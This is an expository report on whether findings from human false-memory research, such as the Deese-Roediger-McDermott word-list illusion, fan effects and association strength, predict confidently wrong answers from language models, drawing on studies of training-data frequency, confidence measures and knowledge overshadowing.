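# What Human False Memory Research Predicts About Confidently Wrong Language Models

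## What false memories and confident model errors are

A false memory is a person's sincere report of remembering something that did not happen, or did not happen that way. Psychologists have produced false memories in the laboratory and identified several conditions that make them more likely, including strong associations in meaning, repeated exposure to a statement, and confusion about where information came from. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make errors that look similar. When a user asks for a date or a book title, the model may give a wrong one fluently and without any sign of doubt, which is commonly called hallucination. If the similarity is more than superficial, the conditions that produce false memories in people should also predict which errors a model makes when those conditions are present in the text it learned from.

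### False memory

Toglia, Schmuller and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception*, distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. Forgetting is an error of omission, while a false memory is an error of commission because it adds something false to a person's account of the past. Lying does this too, but intentionally.

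Guessing is harder to separate from false memory, so some experimenters ask participants to label their own answers. Participants choose "remember" if they recall vivid details, "know" if the item only feels familiar, and "guess" if they are guessing. People who have studied a list of related words often report a related word that was never on it, and they often claim to "remember" that word as frequently as the words they did study.

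Memory tests come in two main forms. In a recall test, the person produces the material unaided. In a recognition test, the experimenter presents an item and the person decides whether it is old or new. Answering "old" to a new item is a false alarm. False recall requires the person to come up with the wrong item themselves, rather than just accept one they are shown.

*Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* (Puddifoot and Bortolotti, 2018) adds a distinction between a memory and a belief about it. A person with Alzheimer's disease may correctly remember an event from thirty years ago but wrongly believe that it happened yesterday. The paper's main argument is that false memory beliefs come from ordinary and useful mechanisms. In one experiment it discusses, people spent ten minutes in an office and later recalled objects that offices usually contain but that this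 one did not. The associations that caused this mistake also let people predict what the next office will contain. This gives the comparison with models some initial plausibility. If false memories are by-products of learning what tends to go with what, rather than symptoms of damage, then another system that learns regularities might have by-products of its own.

Most of these experiments concern events, while most model errors concern facts. In an example from *The ERP correlates of self-knowledge in ageing*, a study of brain recordings, remembering that one read *1984* in Hyde Park yesterday is episodic memory, and knowing that George Orwell wrote it is semantic memory. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* (Addis and Szpunar, 2024) says that Endel Tulving, the psychologist who introduced this distinction, offered it as a preliminary way to organize observations, and that later researchers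 drew the line more sharply than he had. Memories of events routinely contain general knowledge, and many brain-imaging studies find similar activity during both kinds of task. This overlap makes it less strange to apply findings about word lists to questions about authors and capitals, but it does not answer the objection that a model has no past events to remember.

### How a language model acquires facts

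A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns text into probabilities for what comes next. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and a procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that followed more probable. Facts get into the weights as a by-product of prediction, without anyone entering them, because a model can predict text about *1984* more easily if it gives "Orwell" a high probability in the right places.

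Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on invented biographies. Each invented person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the models on sentence patterns held back for that person, so a model could not succeed by repeating a memorized sentence. Learning went through three phases. The models first learned the overall statistics, such as which birthplaces were common. Their performance then stayed flat for a while at the level those statistics allow. Finally, they began to connect particular people with particular attributes. As they learned these connections, they also began to give overconfident wrong answers about people who had never appeared in training, although they were less confident about these people than about those in the training text.

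Language models learn facts largely through repetition. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which researchers inserted fictional facts into training text and found that each exposure produced a tiny update, which decayed unless the fact reappeared. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports experiments that varied how often models with 360 million weights were exposed to invented facts during training. Multiple-choice accuracy rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that a fact's frequency in ordinary training text also strongly predicts whether a model recalls it. However, *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learned and forgot facts throughout training in a pattern that frequency alone did not explain.

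Language models show a difference similar to the one between recall and recognition in human memory. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight models on invented facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They then asked the models either to produce the answer or to judge a proposed one. In every model family, the ability to judge answers developed first, and at some points in training a model could judge well above chance while producing almost nothing correct. They saw the same order in commercial models, which began to answer reliably sooner on heavily covered topics.

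All of this concerns stored knowledge, meaning what a model can answer from its trained weights without having the information in the prompt. Prompt memory is the model's access to the text in its current input, which it can consult word for word. A person taking a memory test can no longer see the study list, but a model with the list in its prompt can still consult it, so a mistake about the list is closer to misreading than to misremembering. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, even though the word was in the prompt. Researchers can learn little about training text from such errors. To study stored knowledge, they use closed-book questions, which the model must answer without consulting a source. A chatbot that searches the web before answering uses both stored knowledge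 and prompt memory, because the search results become part of its prompt.

### Confident errors and three measures of confidence

Researchers use "hallucination" loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It proposes counting a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, and using "hallucination" only for confident responses that are wrong. Similarly, this report uses "confident error" to mean a wrong factual answer that a model gives without any sign of doubt.

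The definition is easy to apply, but it makes confidence depend partly on the instructions. Kim and colleagues put each question to two models in many wordings. Of the questions the models initially got wrong, they answered 36% wrongly every time without ever expressing doubt. When the researchers added an instruction that invited "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, almost entirely because the models expressed uncertainty instead. Many confident errors are therefore confident only because the instructions didn't offer the model that option.

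The wording of an answer can also hide a model's uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if known. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer on its own is a confident error, but the three together look like guesses. Researchers therefore also measure confidence in ways that don't rely on wording, which *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts into three families.

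Token probability comes directly from the model's predictions. An answer usually has several tokens, so a common score is the geometric mean of their probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their product is 0.216 and the score is its cube root, 0.6. Measuring agreement across repeated answers requires no access to the model's internals. The experimenter asks the same question many times and takes the share of the most frequent answer, as in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026). In the birthday example, that share is one in three. Stated confidence is the figure, such as "73%", that the model gives when the prompt asks for one.

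These measures can give different results for the same answer, and the result of a single measure can depend on how it is taken. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them when measuring token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence looked better calibrated, meaning closer to the actual rate of being right. A finding that models are "highly confident" in some error therefore means little unless readers know which measure the researchers used and how they took it. Of these measures, agreement seems closest to what separates a false memory from a guess in people, since false memories last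 and a guess may change from one time to the next.

### The analogy as an argument

Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) have already drawn parallels of this kind in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*. They object to the word "hallucination" because in people it refers to a perception without an outside stimulus, and they propose a set of psychological terms instead. For example, when a model described detritivores correctly and then cited a paper that does not exist, they called the error source amnesia. Their parallels are suggestive, but labeling an error after the fact does not predict anything, and getting predictions requires spelling the comparison out as an argument.

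An analogical argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) defines it, cites accepted similarities between two systems in support of a further similarity. Its conclusion does not follow with certainty. Here the argument runs:

1. In people, certain conditions of study raise the rate of confident false memories. These include strong association, repeated exposure and confusion about sources.
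2. Training text plays the part of the studied material, since it is where the content of a model's stored knowledge comes from.
3. A closed-book question plays the part of the memory test.
4. The same conditions occur in training text, where researchers can measure them or create them on purpose.
5. The conditions have their effect in people because of how the studied material relates to the test, and not because of something that only people have.
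6. Therefore, where training text meets these conditions, models should make more confident errors, and errors of a similar kind.

The argument depends most on premise 5, which has the least support. That premise would fail if, for example, false memories depended on the experience of having been present at an event. A table shows where the other premises are weaker. Its format comes from the philosopher Mary Hesse. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* describes her scheme, which places the familiar system and the new one side by side, with "horizontal" relations between them and "vertical" relations within each.

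| Human experiment | Language model | How good is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Studied material | Training text | Fair. Experimenters know the whole study list; outsiders rarely know a commercial model's training text. |
| Memory test | Closed-book question | Good, if the prompt contains no source. |
| Number of exposures | Occurrences of a statement in training text | Good for invented facts, rough for real ones. |
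| Recall | Producing an answer | Good. |
| Recognition | Judging a proposed answer | **Doubtful.** A person judges "was this on the list?", a model "is this true?" |
| Confidence rating | Token probability, agreement or stated confidence | **Doubtful.** The measures disagree with one another. |
| Memory of an event | No clear counterpart | **Doubtful.** |
| Taking the report to be true | No sign of doubt in the answer | **Doubtful.** Silence about doubt is not belief. |

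Paul Bartha, a later philosopher of analogy, complained that accounts like Hesse's rely too heavily on the horizontal relations, and his complaint applies here. In the human column, experiments have established a vertical relation by showing that the condition produces false memories. Establishing that relation in the model column takes experiments on models, however strong the resemblance across the rows.

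### What would count as a successful prediction

At a minimum, training text with more of the condition should yield more of the expected errors. This is a weak test, because Kalai and colleagues, whose explanation of model errors does not draw on human memory, also expect error rates to rise when the training text contains errors.

More repetitions of a falsehood in training should also produce more errors. The learning curve for invented facts can help choose which repetition counts to test, because training does not distinguish invented facts from false ones. Accuracy on invented facts levelled off near 1,000 exposures, so an experiment that compared 1,000 repetitions of a falsehood with 3,000 might find no difference and miss a large effect between 0 and 300.

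Naming the errors in advance is much harder. In the word-list experiment, the psychologist can write down the word that people will falsely remember before anyone has seen the list. The equivalent for a model is to predict, from the training text alone, which questions it will get wrong and what wrong answers it will give. An example would be predicting that a model will name Sydney as the capital of Australia, rather than Melbourne or Perth, because Sydney occurs with Australia more often than Canberra does. Predicting only that models will make mistakes about capital cities is not specific enough.

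Finally, the analogy has to explain errors better than a simpler account, in which the model lacks the fact and produces something plausible instead. Kalai and colleagues give a statistical version of this account. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model that has had only its initial training should have an error rate at least as high as the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), found no statistical reason to expect such errors on facts that tend to appear more than once. If missing facts cause the errors, they should occur on rarely mentioned topics, often with answers that change from one attempt to the next. False-memory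 conditions should also produce errors on well-covered topics, with the same wrong answer recurring.

But a recurring wrong answer is not decisive on its own. The models that Zucchet and colleagues trained learned which birthplaces were common before they learned anyone's birthplace, and a model in that state could name the same common city every time because it had learned nothing more specific. A fair test therefore needs a question that the model can answer correctly under some other wording, and a predicted wrong answer that is not the most common value of its type. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, first established which facts three models could reliably produce, then changed the prompts until some of the answers were wrong. The models gave between 9% and 43% of those wrong answers with high certainty. A missing fact cannot explain these errors, but it remains open whether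 association, repetition or confused sources can.

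## Word-list false memories, in people and in models' prompts

Association is the easiest of these conditions to study because psychologists can produce false memories with just a list of related words, a method called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott paradigm. The method also looks easy to try on a language model, since an experimenter can put the same list in a prompt and ask which words were on it. Results from models are much weaker than results from people, mostly because of what happens to the list between study and test.

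### The experiment with people

Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, read six lists aloud to 36 undergraduates, at about one word every 1.5 seconds. Each list had twelve words, all associated with one word that was not on it, which psychologists call the critical lure. For the list that included *bed*, *rest* and *awake*, the critical lure was *sleep*. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess.

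The students recalled an average of 65% of the words they had heard across the six lists. They also wrote down the critical lure for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled a word from the middle of a list. All other wrong words together turned up for only 14% of the lists, so the students were not guessing freely. When they wrote down the lure, it was among the last fifth of their answers 63% of the time and among the first fifth only 2% of the time.

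After the sixth list, the students took a recognition test, rating 42 words from 1 (sure the word was new) to 4 (sure it was old). They judged 86% of the studied words and 84% of the critical lures to be old, compared with 21% of words weakly related to the lists and 2% of unrelated words. They were sure a lure was old 58% of the time and sure it was new only 8% of the time. For studied words, they were sure the word was old 75% of the time.

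Some of this comes from the design. Roediger and McDermott chose mostly the lists that had worked best for James Deese in 1959, and the recognition test came after recall, so some students had already written down *sleep*. In their second experiment, which used 24 longer lists, false recall was even higher, at 55%. Recalling a list also made students more likely to recognize both its words and its lure later. But according to a 2021 review by Coane, McBride and colleagues, *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, four or five related words are enough to produce the effect, and warning people about the lure beforehand reduces it without eliminating it.

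Deese's original experiment matters most for a comparison with models because he worked out which lists would cause the error. Only some of his 36 lists reliably produced the lure. He built each list from the words people give in response to the lure, such as *thread* for *needle*. Association in the opposite direction, or how often *thread* and the other list words made people think of *needle*, predicted false recall. Across lists, its correlation with the rate of false recall was 0.87, so it accounted for about three quarters of the variation. One group of people supplied the associations and another took the memory test, so Deese could name the wrong answer and the lists most likely to elicit it without looking at anyone's mistakes.

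### Activation-monitoring theory and fuzzy-trace theory

Activation-monitoring theory explains the error in two steps. Hearing *bed* slightly activates related concepts in a person's memory, including *sleep*. After *rest*, *awake* and nine other words have done the same, *sleep* comes to mind very easily. The person must then work out whether they heard the word or only thought of it, and if they get this wrong, they have a false memory. The theory therefore predicts more false recall when the list words are more strongly associated with the lure, as Deese found. It also predicts more errors in people who are worse at checking where a memory came from. Coane and colleagues cite supporting evidence that older adults and people with lower working memory make more of these errors.

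According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store two records of a list at once, a verbatim trace of the exact words and a gist trace of their general meaning. *Sleep* fits the gist of the list as well as *bed* does, so a person relying on gist will accept both. Verbatim detail can prevent the error, because someone who clearly remembers hearing *snooze* and *doze* may realize that *sleep* was not among the words. Because verbatim traces fade faster than gist, the theory predicts that false memories will outlast true ones. It also predicts that lists with a stronger common theme will produce more false memories.

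These theories are difficult to separate with ordinary lists because the words share a theme and are also associated with the lure. *Critical lure source details are "correctly" attributed* (Tringali and Huff, 2025) describes lists that remove the theme. *Faucet*, *London* and *jog* have nothing obvious in common, but *faucet* leads to *water*, *London* to *bridge* and *jog* to *run*, which all lead to *river*. People who study such a list falsely recognize *river* more often than unrelated words, which is hard to explain by gist because the list has no shared theme.

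Results from other lists support the gist explanation, at least after a delay. The word *right* can mean "correct" or "not left", and experimenters can group the list words by meaning or alternate between the two meanings. Grouping should make the gist clearer without changing the associations. Tringali and Huff report that grouping made no difference on an immediate test but produced more false memories on a delayed one. Association and gist probably both contribute, with gist mattering more as people forget the details. Coane and colleagues conclude that no current theory readily explains all the results.

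The most recent attempt to combine the theories is Parks, Yonelinas and Wahlheim (2026), *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*. They propose that people accept a lure when they falsely recollect some detail of encountering it or when it feels familiar enough, and reject it when they recollect what they actually studied. A model with the list in its prompt can always look up what was studied, so it should be able to reject nearly every lure this way, however strongly the list words are associated with it.

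### Gist as efficient compression

Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020) argue in *Optimal forgetting* that gist is what remains when a memory system with limited room stores an experience efficiently. For a person who knows 10,000 words, storing twelve of them exactly and in order takes about 160 bits, at about 13 bits each. Storing only the theme, such as "words about sleep", takes about 10 bits if there are 1,000 possible themes. The person can then rebuild the list at the test by producing words that usually go with the theme. Most of these guesses will be good, but they will include *sleep*, which wasn't on the list.

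The mathematics comes from rate distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression in which some information is lost. An efficient memory minimizes D + βR, where D is the average error in what it reconstructs, R is the amount of information it stores, and β sets how much weight storage gets relative to error. If β is low, the system can keep the exact words. As β increases, it keeps less detail and relies more on learned associations between words, until at very high β it loses even the theme.

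To test this, Nagy and colleagues trained a small neural network on 40-word samples from Wikipedia. The network, a variational autoencoder, compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from that code. Given ten of the standard word lists, it produced the critical lures about as often as the average studied word, as people do. The match is less impressive because the researchers chose the value of β for immediate recall with the human results in mind.

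Better evidence comes from varying β. As the penalty on storage increased, recall of studied words fell steadily, while recall of lures rose from almost nothing and then fell back. People show a similar pattern over time. In one experiment that Nagy and colleagues cite, recall of studied words dropped sharply over three weeks but recall of lures hardly changed. In another, recall of lures had also nearly disappeared after two months. The comparison is still loose, because the researchers trained a separate network for each value of β instead of letting one memory fade.

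The network also had associations that people do not share. It strongly linked *chair* with *organization* because of the way Wikipedia uses *chair*. Only a quarter of the words on the standard lists were among the 50 closest associates of their lures in the network. Lists that produce false memories in people may therefore work poorly on a model, and a good test would use associations measured in the model's own training text.

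### Word lists in a model's prompt

If false memories come from compression, a model should make few of them about a list in its prompt, where the exact words are still available. Two groups have tested this. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, say they put twelve lists in the first message of a conversation, though their appendix prints eighteen. In each of 168 further messages, they asked whether a particular word had been on any of the lists. They tested six open models (ones whose weights anyone can download), with 30 variations in the wording and layout of the prompt. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 eight lists of fifteen words, then asked it to label 48 words as old or new.

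The table gives the share of each kind of word that people and models accepted as old. For people, the unstudied words are those unrelated to any list.

| Who took the test | Researchers | Critical lures | Other unstudied words | Studied words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Roediger and McDermott | **84%** | 2% | 86% |
| Gemma2-9B | de Langis and colleagues | **20.2%** | 0% | 99.8% |
| Gemma2-27B | de Langis and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 99.1% |
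| Llama3.1-8B | de Langis and colleagues | 6.8% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Llama3.1-70B | de Langis and colleagues | 1.1% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2-7B | de Langis and colleagues | 31.7% | 32.8% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | de Langis and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Cao and colleagues | 11.4% | 5.3% | 100% |

Gemma2-9B comes closest to the human effect. It rejected every control word but only 79.8% of the lures, so its errors depended on association. Qwen2-7B accepted more lures, but it accepted control words just as often, which suggests it was bad at the task in general. The largest model in each of the three families rejected nearly all the lures. People given these lists do much worse, although it is unclear by how much. De Langis and colleagues report 70% false recognition in their main text, but the 63% accuracy in their appendix would mean people accepted only 37% of lures.

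Cao and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's results as highly consistent with the human effect, which seems too strong. The test included eight lures from the lists GPT-4.1 had studied, so its 11.4% acceptance rate amounts to slightly less than one lure per test. At its error rate for other unstudied words, it would have accepted slightly less than half a lure, so the difference is about half a lure per test. People also accepted lures almost as often as studied words, while GPT-4.1 accepted every studied word but only about one lure in nine. Two smaller open models in the same study, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, accepted no lures. The results are compatible with a slight effect of association in GPT-4.1, but they don't reproduce the human illusion.

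These studies also found that the models forgot very little. People remember the middle of a list worst, but GPT-4.1 recognized studied words perfectly at every position. Arithmetic problems between study and test did not affect its recognition of studied words either. The six models tested by De Langis and colleagues repeated strings of up to 50 digits almost without error, whereas people manage about seven. Because the models retained details so well, they had little need to rely on gist.

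All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. De Langis and colleagues left out models that reason step by step before answering, because the human experiments give people little time to think. Newer models would probably do even better on lists this short.

### The fan experiment

Prompt memory does fail in a more human way when the same items appear in many combinations. Psychologists call the number of studied facts that involve an item its fan. If a person studies that the lawyer is in the park and that he is in the church, *lawyer* has a fan of two. People find it harder to recognize facts about items with a higher fan, and are more likely to accept a false recombination, such as the lawyer being in the bank when they had studied that the doctor was there.

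Cao and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on pairs of invented objects and locations, with fans between 1 and 20. They used nonsense names so that associations from training could not help or mislead the model. Each run had 980 studied pairs and 980 recombined ones, and they repeated the experiment five times with new names. GPT-4.1 accepted 16.9% of the recombined pairs at fan 1 and 52.5% at fan 20. It recognized 97.0% of the studied pairs at fan 1 and 98.8% at fan 20.

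The researchers also measured how strongly the model favored "old" over "new", using the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For recombined pairs, the average rose from about −4.7, or odds of roughly 110 to 1 in favor of "new", to 0, meaning no preference. For studied pairs, it rose from 6.6 to 8.3. The model kept the true facts but became worse at telling them apart from false ones made of the same parts.

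The results fit global matching better than ACT-R, a computational theory of human memory in which an item's link to each fact weakens by the natural logarithm of the item's fan. A fan of 20 would weaken the link by about 3 units, so evidence for the studied pairs should have fallen, but in GPT-4.1 it rose. In global matching, a person compares a test item with everything in memory at once and adds up the similarities, so a false pair feels familiar if its parts occurred in many studied facts. Global matching is also an established explanation of the word-list illusion, because *sleep* resembles every word on its list.

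The human data show an effect in the same direction. In an experiment Reder and Ross published in 1983, people's false alarms rose from 9% at a fan of 1 to 22% at a fan of 4, while their recognition of studied facts did not consistently fall. The match between models and people is closer here than anywhere in the word-list results. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge that similar behavior does not establish a shared mechanism, and the design has two complications.

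The model answered all 1,960 questions of a run in a single conversation that kept getting longer. Between the first 280 questions and the last, false alarms rose from 12.7% to 64.9%. The order of the questions was random, so the growing conversation can't explain the effect of fan, but the rise shows that a crowded prompt is enough to cause many errors of this kind. At the highest fan, the model studied 400 pairs, and twenty objects and twenty locations make only 400 pairs. If the researchers paired items only within a level, there were no false pairs left to test. However, the increase began at a fan of 3, so the trend does not depend on the highest level alone.

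### Why the better test concerns training text

Both main theories would predict few errors from a model that can still consult the list, so the models' good performance is not evidence against the analogy. A model's weights are a better counterpart to human memory than its prompt is, because they have limited room to store what the training text contained.

A closer equivalent of the experiment would therefore put the list in the training text. Researchers could train a model on invented documents about a museum collection with thread, a pin, a thimble and other things associated with needles, but no needle. They could then ask the model what the collection contains, without including the documents in the prompt. If it listed a needle more often than it did for a collection of unrelated objects, it would have made the error that people make in Deese's experiment.

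The theories would also predict this error under different conditions. Activation-monitoring theory implies that it should depend on how strongly the listed objects are associated with *needle* in the rest of the training text. Fuzzy-trace theory implies that it should be most common when the model has learned that the collection is about sewing but has not learned the individual objects. The compression account adds that false needles should be most frequent at an intermediate number of repetitions, enough for the model to learn the theme but too few for it to learn the objects.

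## Strong associations in training data

If association works the same way in a model's stored knowledge as in people's memory for word lists, how often words occur together in the training text should predict the model's wrong answers.

### How well association predicts false memory

Psychologists now mostly use a set of 55 lists, which is larger than Deese's. *How gist and association affect false memory* (Chang, Brainerd and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.73 between association and false recall for these lists, somewhat below Deese's figure. Association therefore accounts for about half of the variation in false recall between lists. Association here is the share of people who give the lure as the first word that comes to mind when they see a list word. The reverse measure, how often the lure brings the list words to mind, has a correlation of only 0.08 with false recall.

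Lists differ in many ways, so a correlation across them doesn't show that association causes the error. *Decoupling semantic and associative information in false memories* (Hutchison and Balota, 2005) describes a more direct test from 1997, in which experimenters kept the lure the same and varied how many of the 15 words on the list were associated with it. People falsely recalled the lure 3% of the time when the list had three associates and 30% of the time when it had fifteen.

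Hutchison and Balota separated association from gist by using words with two meanings. On one list, half the words were related to *fall* in the sense of stumbling (*trip*, *clumsy*) and half to *fall* in the sense of autumn (*season*, *leaves*). Other lists had a single theme but the same total strength of association with their lure. The researchers found no difference in false recall or false recognition between the two kinds of list, although the split lists should have produced fewer false memories if these depended on the theme.

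Chang and colleagues measured gist instead by asking 150 students to rate how strongly the words on each list were related in meaning. In an analysis with both measures, association predicted false recall and gist did not, while the reverse was true for false recognition. Association also mattered less on lists with a strong gist. Answering an open question is more like recall than recognition, so association seems the better predictor of which wrong answers a model will produce.

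Statistics from a model's training text may be an adequate substitute for asking people for the first word that comes to mind. In *Multimodal prior knowledge determines false memory formation*, Petilli, Rodio and colleagues (2025) built memory tests for Italian speakers using measures of word similarity that a program had learned from about 639 billion words of text. People falsely recognized new words more often when those words were closer to the studied ones by the text-based measure. Visual similarity between the objects also contributed, though less than language did when the test used words.

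### The prediction for models

For a language model, the words of a question can be treated as the list and the wrong answer as the lure. A confidently wrong answer should then be the one most strongly associated with the question's words in the training text. A person recalling a word list can write down *bed*, *rest* and *sleep* together, but most factual questions allow only one answer, so the right and wrong answers compete. Errors should therefore be most common when the right answer has the weaker association, and the gap between the two associations should predict errors better than the strength of the wrong one alone.

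Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, give a formal version of this idea. For an answer *o* and some part *s* of the prompt, they define the association as

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o | s) / P(o) ]

The association between an answer and a part of the prompt, *s*, is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer becomes when *s* is in the prompt. If a name appears in one output in 1,000 generally, but in one in 50 when the prompt mentions a certain film, the ratio is 20 and the association is the logarithm of 20. If we assume for simplicity that the parts of a prompt act independently, the log probability of an answer is its baseline plus the sum of its associations with every part. A wrong answer is more likely than the right one when its total is higher. In activation-monitoring theory, the effects of list words add up in a similar way.

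In one example, a model called Olmo-7B continued a text about a successful singer, born in New York, whose name starts with "El". Elvis Crespo fits, but the model gave a higher probability to Elton John, who was born in England. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" raised that probability further. The sentence is no evidence that the singer is Elton John, but he wrote songs for the film, so its title often occurs near his name.

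### Knowledge overshadowing

When asked who wrote the paper *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, the model DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of "knowledge overshadowing", in which a popular fact displaces a less popular one with similar wording.

To measure the effect, the researchers built training data from paired groups of statements. The statements in a pair share most of their tokens, but each group has its own distinguishing tokens and its own answer, and one group is larger. An overshadowing error occurs when the prompt contains the smaller group's distinguishing tokens but the model gives the larger group's answer. The researchers define R as the rate of these errors divided by the rate at which the model gives the larger group's answer when that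 answer is correct. Without this division, a model that had learned nothing would appear immune to overshadowing.

They then varied three things:

- **Relative popularity (P)** is the number of popular statements divided by the number of less popular ones.
- **Relative length (L)** is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part.
- **Model size (S)** is the number of weights.

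The models learned from scratch on sequences of random tokens, so the statements had no meaning and the researchers knew exactly how often each one appeared. P went up to 100, L also went up to 100, and S ranged from 160 million to 13 billion. In each case R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the variable:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)  R(L) = β log(L/L_c)  R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

Here α, β and γ are the slopes, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the values at which each line reaches zero. Each formula holds the other two variables fixed. The lines can't continue indefinitely, because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

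For example, Rossini's 1816 opera *The Barber of Seville* is much more famous than Paisiello's 1782 opera of the same name. Suppose, for illustration, that the training text contains 100 statements that Rossini composed the 1816 opera and 10 that Paisiello composed the 1782 one, so P is 10. In the question "Who composed the 1782 opera The Barber of Seville?", only "1782" distinguishes Paisiello's opera from Rossini's. It is one of nine words, so L is 9 if every word is one token. Suppose also that α is 0.3 with base-10 logarithms and that P_c is 1. Then R is 0.3, so if the model correctly answers "Rossini" to the 1816 question 90% of the time, it should wrongly answer "Rossini" to the 1782 question 27% of the time.

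If there are 1,000 statements about Rossini's opera instead of 100, P becomes 100, R becomes 0.6, and the expected error rate doubles to 54%, even though the number of statements about Paisiello's opera hasn't changed. To return the rate to 27%, there would have to be 100 statements about Paisiello's opera.

Lengthening a question works much like adding associates to a word list, because it can add words that lead to the popular answer while the part that leads to the right one stays the same. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how likely a dead cat in Schrödinger's box was to be alive when the box was opened, and it correctly answered 0%. When they described the contents of the box at greater length but kept the word "dead", it answered 50%. This is only one pair of prompts, so it is an example of the effect and not a test of it.

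The researchers fitted the lines to models trained only on random tokens, then used them to predict error rates in existing models after further training on invented statements about places, dates, logic and other subjects. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, which would be 4 percentage points for a true rate of 50%. Besides the number of errors, the design specifies in advance which wrong answer to expect, as Deese's did.

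However, some of these errors may have occurred because the model learned which answer was most common. In one set, five invented events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and the event descriptions had little in common apart from the question. A model that put the Istanbul event in Dubai may have learned only that Dubai was the usual answer. This explanation is less likely for the random-token experiment, which used many sets with different answers, so an answer that was common in one set was not common overall.

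### Errors about facts the model knows

Overshadowing should also produce errors when a model has learned both facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests for such errors. The researchers paired scientists with similar careers and wrote a description that fits both, then added a fact that rules one out. For example, a description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi until it adds that this physicist did not formulate special relativity. The model has to choose between the two names. In separate questions, the researchers checked whether it knew the deciding fact about each scientist.

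The table shows how four model families did on 2,925 questions at two levels of reasoning effort. For DeepSeek, the two levels are its non-reasoning and reasoning versions.

| Model | Reasoning | Error rate | Error rate when it knew both facts | Share of errors where it knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
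| DeepSeek V3.2 | Low | **37.2%** | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | High | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 2.6% | **80%** |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% |

In most settings, more than half of the errors concerned facts that the model had answered correctly when asked about each one separately. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but the models got both facts wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings. Gemini's low rates should be treated with some caution because Gemini helped write the questions.

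These results show that the models failed to use knowledge they had, but they don't show that association was the reason. Hu and colleagues had no access to the models' training text, so they could not measure associations in it. They did test one simple version of the explanation, that models pick the more famous person. They measured fame by the length, page views and external links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. But all eight settings produced fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. For GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others.

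This is hard to explain if models favor the more frequent name. One possible reason is that models have learned more about famous people's lives, including the fact that rules them out. Hu and colleagues conclude that the relevant association is between a person and a particular award, employer or field. That is plausible and fits the human results, in which false memory depends on how strongly the particular list words evoke the lure. But they reached this explanation after seeing the data.

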